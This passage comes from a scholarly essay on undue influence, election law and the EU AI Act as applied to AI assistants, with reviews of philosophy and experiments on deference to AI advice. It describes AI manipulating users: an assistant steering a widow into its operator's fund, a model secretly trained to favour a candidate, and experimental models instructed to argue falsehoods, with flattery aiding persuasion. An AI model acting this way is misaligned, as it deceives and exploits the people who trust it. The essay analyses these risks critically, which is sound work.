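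Six days before the vote, the Weekly Desh, a local newspaper in Bengali and English with a circulation of about 20,000, printed a letter in Bengali only from 101 imams and religious scholars. Hoque had signed first. The letter first acknowledged that everyone was free to choose a candidate. It praised the borough's progress in housing, education and relations between faiths, and complained that opponents had made Islamophobia an election issue, targeted mosques and insulted Muslims. It ended by declaring "unlimited support for Mayor Lutfur Rahman" and urging residents to "unite against the falsehood and injustice".

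Mawrey found the letter remarkably similar to the Bishop of Meath's, although it did not mention sin, punishment or the afterlife. He read the imams as telling Muslims that their religion was under attack and that they had a duty to vote for the man who would defend it. There was also evidence that canvassers had spoken of religious duty before the poll and at polling stations. He said that many pious and traditionalist voters would "accept the word of their religious leaders as authoritative". He inferred that the letter mattered because someone had taken the trouble to gather 101 signatures, but that effort is better evidence of the organisers' hopes than of voters' reactions.

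Mawrey did not accuse the clerics of bad faith in supporting Rahman. He assumed that Hoque sincerely thought Rahman's re-election was best for the community, and he said that most of the signatories had exerted undue influence unwittingly. As in *Allcard v Skinner*, their sincerity was no defence. Mawrey held Rahman personally guilty because Rahman had been a party to the clerics' influence.

### Criticism of the ruling

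Critics objected first to Mawrey's reading of the statute. Giles Fraser, a Church of England priest and commentator, asked the barrister Martin Chamberlain QC for an opinion on it. Chamberlain argued that section 115 required someone to inflict or threaten an injury, and that urging believers to vote for a candidate did neither. The legal scholar Megan Pearson, in *Undue spiritual influence and the permissible interaction of religion and politics*, describes the three situations he distinguished:

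1. a cleric tells followers how to vote on pain of expulsion
2. a cleric says they have a moral or religious duty to vote for or against someone
3. a cleric gives an opinion on the merits of a candidate.

In Chamberlain's view, asserting a duty was lawful. Mawrey and the Meath judges thought it was not.

Pearson doubts that the imams asserted a religious duty. They argued that Rahman had served the community well and that his opponents would divide it, which are political arguments. Saying that a candidate is good for a religious group is different from saying that its doctrine requires a vote for him. This objection is strong if we consider only the letter's wording. Mawrey's answer depends on who signed the letter and who read it, and if that is enough, clerics with devoted followers can hardly endorse anyone without risking a finding of undue influence.

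His treatment of the audience was also controversial. UK Human Rights Blog's *Spiritual Injury voids Mayor's Election* (2015) quotes his view that it would be wrong to judge the borough's Muslims by the standards of a "largely agnostic metropolitan elite". Some press coverage suggested the court was intruding on an unpopular minority. Pearson accepts that whether a statement is lawful may depend on who makes it, because its effect on voters is what matters. But Pearson warns against relying on stereotypes, which the Irish judges appear to have done.

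No higher court has settled the argument. In the High Court's *Rahman, R (on the application of) v Local Government Election Court* (2016), two judges called Rahman's challenge to the finding of spiritual influence arguable and allowed it to proceed. They refused to reopen the finding of bribery, so his five-year ban from office would have stood even if he had won. Pearson reports that he did not pursue the case. In March 2016, the police said they had insufficient evidence of criminal offences. According to 11KBW's *Local Government Election Court*, they added that the petition had been a civil process with different rules on evidence and liability.

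The United Kingdom's three law commissions proposed removing religion from the offence. They would have prohibited any "improper pressure", including pressure that a reasonable person would regard as improperly impeding a free vote. Pearson largely agreed, because religion is not the only pressure that people find hard to resist. Sir Eric Pickles, who had reviewed electoral fraud for the government, objected that spiritual leaders can make believers feel they have no real choice, whereas people understand statements from the media or business as opinion.

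Parliament kept the reference to religion and added "undue spiritual pressure" to "spiritual injury". A court applying section 114A therefore no longer needs to find a threat of injury. This weakens Chamberlain's objection, but the court still has to decide when spiritual pressure is undue.

### Consumer law

Article 2(j) of the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which protects consumers from traders, defines undue influence as "exploiting a position of power in relation to the consumer" to apply pressure, even without force or threats, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The consolidated text dated 27 September (European Union, 2026) still contains this definition, although the European Commission is reexamining the directive as part of a wider review of digital fairness.

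Under Article 8, a commercial practice is aggressive, and therefore unlawful, if it meets two conditions. It must significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, or be likely to, through harassment, coercion or undue influence. It must also lead the consumer to a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken, or be likely to. Article 9 lists what a court or authority must consider:

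- the timing, place, nature and persistence of the practice
- threatening or abusive language or behaviour
- exploitation of a misfortune that the trader knows about and that is serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement
- onerous obstacles to cancelling a contract or switching to another trader
- threats to take action that would be illegal.

Some of this resembles the signs of overpersuasion in *Odorizzi*, but the directive is easier to enforce in one respect, because authorities can order a trader to stop without proving that anyone lost money or that the trader acted intentionally or negligently. The usual standard is the practice's likely effect on an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and observant. If a practice is likely to affect only people who are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, and the trader could have foreseen this, the standard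 is its likely effect on the average member of that group.

Undue influence under the directive requires pressure as well as a position of power. An expert whose clients follow every calm recommendation may have great power over them without pressuring them. The directive also covers only transactional decisions, which are decisions about buying, paying for, keeping or disposing of a product, or about using a contractual right, so it does not cover votes. If an assistant repeatedly pressed an anxious user to buy a subscription for better election advice, Article 8 could apply to the purchase but not to the vote.

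### The EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and the result must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Much of this wording resembles the consumer directive's, but the ban is not limited to purchases, and it adds the requirement of significant harm.

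The company need not have intended the harm. However, in guidance issued in February 2025, the European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and lets people decide for themselves.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the compliance website agentliability-eu (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, added two more bans, which apply from 2 December 2026. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, they cover AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented and material depicting child sexual abuse.

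Article 14 deals with deference more directly. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias while doing so. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, including elections, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

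The election category covers systems "intended to be used for influencing" the outcome of a vote or how people vote. The reason, according to Recital 62 of the Act, is the risk of "undue external interference with the right to vote". Software that only helps a campaign with its logistics is exempt. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026) describes the high-risk rules as particularly relevant to election integrity.

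Whether the EU AI Act's high-risk rules cover assistants depends on the word "intended". Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft bases a system's status on its intended purpose, regardless of human involvement. Under the Act, the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documents establish that purpose. A general assistant that its developer offers for writing, coding and research is therefore probably not high-risk, even if millions of people ask it how to vote. An app that recommends candidates is a harder case, because its maker would say it is meant to inform voters, not to influence them.

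Even for a high-risk system, Article 14 would do little for voters. It concerns the people whose job is to supervise the system, such as a bank employee who reviews an AI's credit assessments. A voter who asks an app for advice is not supervising it in that sense.

### What each prohibition requires

| Rule | Conduct | Position of power | Intent | Harm or effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 114A | A listed act, such as a threat or undue spiritual pressure | Not required | The purpose of influencing or impeding a vote, or in most cases of punishing one | No changed vote required |
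| India, section 123(2) | Interference with an electoral right | Not required, but the person needs a link to a candidate | Exercising a legal right is exempt if there is no intent to interfere | An attempt is enough |
| Consumer directive, Articles 2(j) and 8 | Pressure | Required | Not required for an order to stop | A likely effect on free choice and on a purchase or similar decision |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Not required | No intent to harm required | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

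Suppose a voter in London asks an assistant which candidate for mayor to choose. It names one and gives honest reasons, and she votes for that candidate because she trusts the assistant. Section 114A would not apply, because nobody has threatened, intimidated or deceived her or put spiritual pressure on her. The Ballot Secrecy Act would not apply even if she read the answer on her phone in the booth, because the Act concerns a person who is there with her. In India, section 123(2) would not cover the answer unless a candidate's side was behind it, and even then an honest recommendation would hardly count as interference. In an EU country, consumer law would not cover her vote, and Article 5(1)(a) would not apply because the assistant used no manipulative technique.

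*Erlam* comes closest, because Mawrey based his finding on the standing that voters saw in the clerics. But he applied a law on spiritual injury, and under the older Longford test even a priest could do what this assistant did. A religious group might break section 114A if it ran a chatbot that spoke as a cleric and told believers that God required their vote. A secular assistant's reputation for knowledge is not spiritual, however much its users trust it.

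If the developer had secretly trained the assistant to favour one candidate and disguise the bias, Article 5(1)(a) would be more likely to apply. A regulator would still have to show that the changed votes amounted to significant harm. Section 114A would probably still not apply, because its rule on deception covers only the administration of elections.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms and search engines must also assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections, whether or not those risks involve pressure or manipulation. The Digital Omnibus makes those assessments the starting point for supervising AI built into such services. A regulator could therefore ask about the combined effect of millions of honest recommendations, even if none was unlawful on its own.

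## Whether the legal tests fit an AI assistant

Suppose the widow from the earlier example trusts an AI assistant instead of a financial adviser, and the other facts are almost the same. For three years she has asked it about every decision on her savings and done what it recommended. It then suggests moving three quarters of the money into a property fund that pays less interest than her bank and is run by the company that operates the assistant. She agrees.

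Courts have generally applied the doctrine of undue influence to influence between humans, whereas an AI assistant is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans have defined. Paterson and Bant (2026) address this difference in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*. They recognise that these services offer expertise and personalised advice, but are concerned that they could exert undue influence on users' choices.

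### Who the influencer is

The widow might blame the model (the program that wrote the advice), the developer that trained it, or the deployer (the business that offers it to her). She cannot sue the model, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing it could give back. With an app such as ChatGPT, the developer and the deployer are the same company. They are different companies if, for example, a bank licenses another company's model and presents it to customers as a retirement adviser.

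In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), Marks would hold the deployer responsible because it placed the system in front of a vulnerable user. He thinks an AI system, unlike earlier technologies, can create a legal duty through what it says and the trust it builds. If the bank's chatbot told the widow to leave her savings to it, the bank might be held responsible for that statement even though no employee wrote or approved it.

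This works less well when the deployer did not cause the problem. The bank may have no way to discover that the developer trained the model to favour certain funds. If the widow downloads a free model and runs it on her own computer, she is the deployer.

### Whether there was a relationship of trust

English courts would not presume that an assistant had influence over its user, so the widow would have to prove that she trusted it. If the app has kept her conversations, the transcript of three years of questions and answers would be better evidence than most claimants have.

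Some philosophers would say that the widow relied on the assistant without trusting it. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a widely accepted view that trust is possible only between agents who can be accountable for their actions. On that view, people can rely on a program, as they rely on a bridge, but they cannot trust it. But Lord Nicholls's list of relevant expressions included reliance and dependence as well as trust. The court would also consider how far the widow had depended on the assistant, whether or not it could deserve her trust.

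Marks approaches the relationship through fiduciary law, which requires someone such as a trustee or solicitor to act loyally in another person's interests. More than a decade ago, the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries", but the law never adopted the idea. In Marks's view, platforms lacked what fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, a meaningful delegation of decisions by the user, and vulnerability that comes from trust. The AI systems that companies now market as advisers, therapists and companions do have these features.

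Whether a system creates fiduciary duties would depend on how the company markets and designs it, how it presents itself in conversation and how people rely on it. Marks describes a spectrum. At one end, companies deliberately market systems for roles that fiduciaries traditionally fill. At the other, users project onto a system an authority it never claimed. A chatbot sold as a retirement adviser would be near the first end. ChatGPT was closer to the second, at least on voting, when it told Adam Johnson that it should not tell him how to vote.

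The deployer would owe duties only within the scope of what the system undertook to do, not all the obligations of a human doctor or lawyer. The duty of loyalty would bar the widow's deployer from steering her into its own fund for its own benefit, and the duty of care would require competence suited to what the system was built for and can do. The deployer would also have to keep what she disclosed confidential. Marks would not let companies escape these duties through standard terms of service, and he thinks courts could impose the duties now without new legislation.

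The doctrine of undue influence may apply more readily than fiduciary law when a user projects authority onto an assistant. English courts give more weight to how much the claimant trusted the other party than to who encouraged that trust. A deployer that never called its assistant an adviser could therefore owe the user no fiduciary duty on Marks's approach and still have to explain a very large gift.

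DiPaola and Calo, in *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, criticise the law for usually treating vulnerability as a fixed status, such as being a child or having a disability. They prefer the philosopher Florencia Luna's description of it as "a layer and not a label", meaning that anyone can be vulnerable in some situations. Their example is a healthy man who belongs to no group that the law protects, but who has suffered a trauma and becomes attached to a companion chatbot. This criticism applies to California's elder-abuse statute more than to the English doctrine, under which any adult can try to prove that a relationship gave someone else influence.

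### What the user gave up

The widow's investment calls for an explanation as plainly as the loan to her adviser did. *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* (2026) points out that the AI Act does not apply in the United Kingdom, so the investment's validity would depend on contract law and equity even if the EU banned the technique the assistant used.

But companies usually gain much less from each user. According to DiPaola and Calo, the companion app Replika charged $60 for a yearly subscription, and the company said that about a quarter of its users paid. Small payments from many devoted users can support an entire business, but a court would be unlikely to ask any one of them to explain paying $60 for a service they enjoy.

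An honest voting recommendation usually involves no transaction. A vote for Capito or Anderson also needs no explanation, because thousands of people vote for each of them for ordinary reasons. A pattern that calls for explanation might appear only across many users, for example if an assistant's recommendations doubled a small party's share of the vote among the people who consulted it. The doctrine of undue influence has no procedure for assessing such a pattern, because a court examines how one person came to make one decision.

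DiPaola and Calo make a related point about Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used personal data to target political messages before the 2016 American election. They say the firm exploited its targets without their knowledge, for their beliefs rather than their money. Someone who suspects a company of taking too much money can check a bank statement, but no comparable record shows how a belief changed.

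### What would count as independent advice

The deployer could try to show that the widow had decided independently. Advice from a second chatbot would be weaker evidence of this if that chatbot ran on the same model or had learned from similar material, because it might repeat the same mistake. Advice from a human who only put her question to the same assistant would be no better. Links to sources are more useful, because she could check them, but the assistant chose which ones to show her.

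Even proper legal advice may not free someone from undue influence. In a June 2025 email discussion, *UKSC on undue influence*, the legal scholar Robert Stevens criticised a new UK Supreme Court ruling. He accepted that a solicitor's explanation can change someone's mind in an ordinary relationship of trust, but argued that cases of undue influence are by definition different. If someone goes ahead with a plainly bad transaction after a lawyer has explained why it is bad, he wrote, that is probably the best sign of undue influence a lender will ever get.

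If he is right, a line under the chat window saying that AI can make mistakes would do very little. Having the assistant play down its own authority might not help either. In *Hartigan*, the Hare Krishna founders told their follower that her gift was too large, and the court still set it aside.

A real weakness in the comparison, however, is that voters are usually much freer than Miss Allcard was. Her order forbade her to seek outside advice without permission, whereas someone who asks Claude about a ballot can also read a newspaper or call a friend. But other sources help only those who consult them, and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites research in which fewer than 1% of people who saw one of Google's AI summaries clicked on a link to its sources.

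### The case against the comparison

Miss Allcard's will gave way to Miss Skinner's, but an assistant has no will in the ordinary sense. Lord Nicholls's typical defendant betrays a trust by preferring his own interests, but an assistant has no interests to prefer and gains nothing when the widow follows its advice. A sceptic could therefore say that a user who follows an assistant's bad advice has only been misinformed, and that the law of negligence and misrepresentation already covers this.

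In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) reply to the part about will. They agree that AI systems lack minds in any conventional sense, but argue that legal intent has never simply described someone's mental state. Courts routinely infer intent, impute it and sometimes invent it, because they need it to allocate blame and decide which acts have legal effect. A company has no mind either, yet in law it can intend to make a contract. *Allcard v Skinner* strengthens the reply, since the presumption of undue influence does not require anyone to have intended harm.

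The part about interests has a different answer, because an assistant can exert influence for somebody else's benefit. DiPaola and Calo borrow an example from the media scholar Judith Donath. People play fetch with a dog because the dog enjoys it, but if a robot dog shows enjoyment, its manufacturer has probably decided that it should. An assistant's friendliness may serve its developer in the same way. The trade publication Forkast reports that *Designing Loyalty*, an August 2026 brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, warns of agents that put their developers' commercial interests ahead of users' needs. The brief calls for a fiduciary duty on the companies that build and deploy these agents, because telling users about the problem does not stop it. Erickson's *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) also proposes a fiduciary standard for conversational agents, as a principle for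 designers as well as lawyers.

The law already recognises influence for a third party's benefit. In the *Etridge* cases, husbands allegedly exerted the influence and the banks received security over the homes. In *Erlam*, the clerics influenced voters and Rahman gained the votes. An assistant that recommends a candidate because a campaign has paid its developer would fit this pattern well, but one that answers honestly and whose developer has no stake in the election would not. *Allcard* shows that honest influence can be undue, but even in that case Miss Skinner had received the railway stock.

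Remedies are also a problem. A court can undo a gift by ordering the recipient to return it, but it cannot order a voter to stop believing something. Election law partly avoids this problem, because a judge can void an entire election without identifying the affected votes. That remedy makes sense when a candidate was a party to the misconduct, but it would be absurd to unseat a candidate because many of her voters had consulted ChatGPT without her involvement. For beliefs and votes, then, only rules that apply before an assistant gives advice, such as Marks's duty of loyalty, could do much good.

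Finally, it is ordinary to rely on a good source. C.S. Lewis said that "ninety-nine per cent of the things you believe are believed on authority", and nobody thinks a patient needs legal protection because she took her doctor's word for a diagnosis. Tjong Tjin Tai, in *Contract Law and Persuasive Design*, observes that contract law also lets sellers use marketing and sales skill to influence people, short of abusive practices, and that there is hardly any theory of why, or of where the limit lies. Keren (2023), in *The Unbearable Narrowness of Undue Influence*, would extend the doctrine to all manipulation in contracts, since digital techniques exploit psychological weaknesses that everyone shares. But even this wider doctrine would not cover honest advice from a reliable assistant. Whether there is anything wrong with following such advice depends on when it is reasonable to take someone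 else's word.

### Taking an authority's word

Linda Zagzebski holds that a real authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons, which philosophers call pre-emption. She adapted this view from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of political authority. As Jäger (2022) explains her view in *Epistemic Authority*, I should treat someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that believing them is more likely to give me the truth than working it out myself.

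The track-record argument for pre-emption, which also goes back to Raz, can be shown with numbers. Suppose a source answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, I answer 70% correctly, and our mistakes are unrelated. We will disagree on about 34 of 100 questions, and the source will be right on about 27 of those. I will get about 90 right if I always follow the source, but only about 80 if I keep my own answer in a random half of our disagreements.

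The case for deferring to an authority changes if people can tell which disagreements they are right about. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route and took off without explaining why. Bocheński followed him, but the instructor had apparently not considered Bocheński's reasons, which seem to have been good. Lange thinks this danger is greater with AI, because users who know how often a system succeeds may assume that it has taken their reasons into account. For example, a voter who has watched a local hospital close might set that knowledge aside and accept an answer that doesn't reflect it.

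Pre-emption also seems wasteful when the authority agrees with me. Katherine Dormandy argues that if *a* is the fact that an authority believes *p*, and *r* is my own independent reason for *p*, then

Pr(*p* | *a* and *r*) > Pr(*p* | *a*)

The claim is more probable given both the reason *r* and the authority's word than given the authority's word alone. Defenders of pre-emption answer that the authority has often considered *r* already, so I would be counting it twice. Jäger doubts this, because a reason and the fact that an expert finds it convincing are different pieces of evidence. He accepts that pre-emption may still make sense for someone who knows nothing about the subject and has a highly reliable source.

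Jennifer Lackey raises a more political objection. People who grow up among extremists may conscientiously judge that their leaders are the best guides to the truth. If they replace all their own reasons with the leaders' views, they have little left to correct the mistake with. Jäger answers that such leaders are not real authorities, because they are not better placed to know, but admits this does not help people who have already chosen badly.

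Pre-emption resembles undue influence. The court in *Odorizzi* described undue influence as persuasion that overcomes the will without convincing the judgement, and a person who follows Zagzebski's advice also adopts a belief without letting her own judgement of the evidence decide it. The difference between a sensible patient and a victim of undue influence must therefore be whether the source really knows better and whose interests it serves. Courts look for a transaction that calls for an explanation, which is a rough way to detect a source that doesn't know better or serves the wrong interests.

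### Whether an AI can be an authority

The usual definition of an epistemic authority excludes software, because it describes someone who has superior knowledge and intends to share it. Rico Hauswald (2025) proposes a functional definition instead. Bell (2026) explains in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that, under this definition, something is an epistemic authority if facts about it indicate the truth of a claim strongly enough that a person should believe it. An AI system without beliefs or intentions could meet this definition by being reliable.

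Bell objects that tree rings would meet it too, since they reliably indicate a tree's age. He would rather keep the human concept and reason about AI as if it were a human source, except where the differences between them matter to the question. For a layperson choosing between two systems, for example, Bell would look at their track records, biases and agreement with other sources, just as with human experts. Sincerity makes no difference to that choice, though it would matter more to someone who wanted to know whether a source had betrayed them.

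Other critics focus on responsibility. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that if language models cannot be accountable for what they say, they cannot be epistemic authorities. Hauswald replied in *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* The question is fair, because a source can be accurate even if it is indifferent to the truth. Sparrow (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argues that a machine's outputs can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. On this view, a company that advertises an assistant as an adviser but disclaims responsibility in its terms of service has removed the justification for believing what the assistant says. Marks criticizes the same practice as opportunistic.

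These disputes are about what makes something an authority. In an undue influence case, a court considers the influence someone actually had, so it could find that the widow's assistant had influence over her even if Mizrahi is right that no language model is an authority.

### Visible reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Users may see these steps, a summary of them or just a label such as "analysing". *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that this display makes a system look like a superior mind. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" resemble human deliberation, but studies have found that the steps do not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

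The paper divides the effect into two parts. Human-like language makes the system seem able to judge a difficult matter, but people defer to it when they also believe that it knows more than they do. A long-standing image of machines as precise and objective encourages that belief. In one study the paper describes, some participants saw an AI explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

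Users may then commit what the paper calls the fallacy of composition, by assuming that a system that succeeds at one task is competent at others. A model that detects pneumonia well on chest scans may be poor at recognising rare diseases. Similarly, a voter who sees an assistant work carefully through two candidates' tax plans might assume it is equally good at deciding which plan is fairer.

The argument is mostly conceptual. The paper does not claim that visible reasoning always increases deference, and it describes the evidence from outside medicine as largely anecdotal. It recommends that companies actively discourage asking models to give users reasons for their answers. This would leave a voter who asks a model which candidate to support with only a name to accept or reject. If the model also told her how the candidate voted on a border bill, she could check that against the public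 record, even though the explanation might reveal nothing reliable about the model's internal process.

### Accuracy on facts and judgement on values

If the track-record argument is sound, deference should become more reasonable as AI improves. Forecasting is a good test because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. The website Metaculus runs tournaments that let people compare AI forecasting bots with professional forecasters.

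If the best bots in a tournament match the professionals, people have a strong reason to take those bots' forecasts seriously, including on political questions such as whether a bill will pass. They have a weaker reason to trust a general assistant's predictions in a chat, because those bots may forecast better than the assistant does. Forecasting skill does not directly support an assistant's view on whether the bill should pass, which no future event will settle.

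Philosophers disagree about moral deference even when the source is a reliable human. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who stops thinking about whether eating meat is wrong and believes a trustworthy friend who says it is. Eleanor may even know that she is right, but she does not understand why, so she cannot give reasons for her view or work out what follows in a new case. David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), considers a man who has repeatedly supported wars and later thought them unjust, while a friend judged them more accurately from the start. If he insists on his own judgement about the next war, he exposes other people to a greater risk of injustice for the sake of his independence.

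Enoch's argument has force for voting, because other people also have to live with the result. But it requires evidence that the friend judges better, and voters who disagree about values will also disagree about what counts as evidence. An accurate assistant can still help with a decision about values by correcting a voter's mistaken beliefs about what a policy does and working out which party fits her stated priorities, but it cannot set those priorities for her.

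Zagzebski says I may also treat someone as an authority if beliefs I take from them are more likely to survive my own conscientious reflection. A voter could apply this test to questions of value that have no agreed answers, by asking a year later whether she still endorses the votes an assistant recommended. But if she has spent that year discussing politics with the same assistant, it may have shaped her reflection too. An assistant that mostly agreed with her would also pass easily, because she would be looking back on views she already held.

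## Experiments on taking advice from AI and from people

Psychologists study how people take advice with a simple procedure. A participant answers a question, receives advice and then gives a final answer. When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the participant moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

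Suppose a participant estimates that 400 people will apply for a city grant. An adviser says 600, and she revises her estimate to 480. She has moved 80 of the 200 between the two original estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The weight is above 1 if she moves past the adviser's estimate and below 0 if she moves away from it.

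Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, connect weight of advice to trust. In their model, a person averages her own estimate and the advice, weighting each by how precise she thinks it is. If her weight of advice is *w*, she treats the advice as *w*/(1 − *w*) times as precise as her own estimate. A weight of 0.4 means she treats it as two thirds as precise, and 0.75 means three times as precise. A researcher can't tell from the weight whether an argument convinced her or she simply respects the adviser.

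### How two measures can rank the same advisers differently

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an experiment in which 69 people on a university course played city managers and made forecasts. Labels presented the advice as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had fixed all the numbers in advance. Their two measures of reliance ranked the sources differently. When they averaged the weight of advice within each participant and then across participants, the human expert scored highest at 0.44, followed by the personal assistant at 0.41 and the city's system at 0.38. When they fitted a single weight to all the rounds together, the city's system scored highest at 0.65, with the other two at 0.55.

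The fitted weight gives a round more influence the further the advice was from the first answer, in proportion to the square of that distance. An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. A participant starts at 500 each time, and each adviser recommends 510 in one round and 700 in another:

| | Final answer after advice of 510 | Final answer after advice of 700 | Average weight | Fitted weight |
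|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 500 (weight 0) | 660 (weight 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Adviser B | 505 (weight 0.5) | 600 (weight 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adviser B ranks higher on the average, but Adviser A ranks higher on the fitted weight because the fit counts the round with the larger gap 400 times as much as the other. In the real experiment, neither ranking is secure, since the margins of error overlap and each adviser appeared with different tasks. Still, whether people seem to rely more on an AI or on an expert can depend on the formula used to measure reliance.

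Both measures also leave out people who never see the advice. In some rounds, participants could see the personal assistant's recommendation only if they typed a code in time. They saw it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code, but in only 20% when the code had ten characters and they had eight seconds. Twenty of the 69 participants never saw it in these rounds.

An AI assistant's influence can also change what other advisers say. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, an adviser who expects a client to get a wrong figure from an AI does best to exaggerate in the opposite direction. If the true number is 500 and the AI will give 460, the adviser can say 540, and a client who averages the two gets 500. An adviser who wants the client to believe a wrong figure can use the same strategy.

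### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Liu and Sinchaisri recount two seemingly conflicting findings from research on machine advice before chatbots. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes (algorithm aversion). Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people sometimes prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's (algorithm appreciation). Both findings can hold if people expect a lot from a machine at first and lower their expectations when they see it fail. But this research mostly concerned systems that gave a number or a simple choice, whereas an assistant can also explain its advice, answer objections and compliment the user.

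### An assistant that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn which assistants to trust. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than a perfect scale model of the Earth of the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

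In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of those with the always-right assistant switched, compared with 80% for the half-right one and 61% for the one that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations. The students felt unsure about these questions, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. In a survey afterwards, students with the always-wrong assistant rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, even though most had taken its advice in the fifth conversation.

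Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students who never learned the correct answers. The three assistants persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of them, so persuasion no longer depended on the assistant's record.

Experiment 3 set a harder test. The fifth question was the one that each of 420 students had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant had to talk them out of it. Some students saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" that named the answer and gave no reasons. (LLM stands for large language model.) The table gives the share who abandoned their correct answer:

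| | After an always-right record | After an always-wrong record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The gap between 48% and 38% could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that a bad record helps an assistant. With feedback, students learned to distrust the bad assistant and trust the good one. The good assistant's record of being right made its first false claim much more effective. Two thirds of the students who had seen it succeed four times abandoned a correct answer they had been nearly certain of when it contradicted them.

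People notice some errors without help. In the early conversations of Experiment 2, students who disagreed with the always-right assistant deferred to it 83% of the time, compared with 53% for the always-wrong one. By the fifth conversation, they trusted both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

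Even students who received feedback could not tell why the assistant had been wrong. They thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the assistant to mislead them. A voter who notices an assistant's mistake about a candidate has the same difficulty, since a gap in the model's knowledge can look like a bias its developer put there.

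### Language models against human advisers

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues paired 263 American adults with either a language model or another participant, and everyone received feedback. People ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time after talking to the model and 65% of the time after talking to a person, including conversations where the adviser agreed with them from the start. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed. There, the model persuaded people 90% of the time if its earlier advice had always been right, and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. A human adviser's record made little difference (51% against 45%).

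The design cannot show whether this result came from AI having a higher standing than human advisors. The researchers told participants only that they would talk to "an advisor". Nearly all of those who talked to the model guessed that it was an AI. About half of those who talked to a person also guessed that they were talking to an AI, and this mistaken belief did not make them noticeably easier to persuade.

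The difference was in the text. The model's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and used mathematics far more often. Even when the assigned answer was true, human advisers said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model. One told a participant that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". The human advisers were also ordinary participants, so the result is weak evidence of how an assistant would compare with a physics teacher.

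The hints in Experiment 3 come closer to isolating the effect of the assistant's perceived authority, because they gave no reasons that could convince students. Overall, 17% of students who saw a hint gave up their correct answer, compared with about 3% expected by chance. Conversations persuaded 42%, so most of the assistant's influence on these questions came from what it said, which was false. The experiment did not test the same hint from an unnamed stranger, so even the 17% may partly reflect a willingness to follow any suggestion.

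Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the feature of the conversations most clearly associated with successful persuasion. An assistant that complimented the participant in its first message was more likely to succeed, though the study cannot prove that the compliment was the cause. Explicit appeals to authority, such as citing experts, were rare and tended to be associated with failure. People who described themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade, while people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat more resistant.

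### Why civic questions give so little feedback

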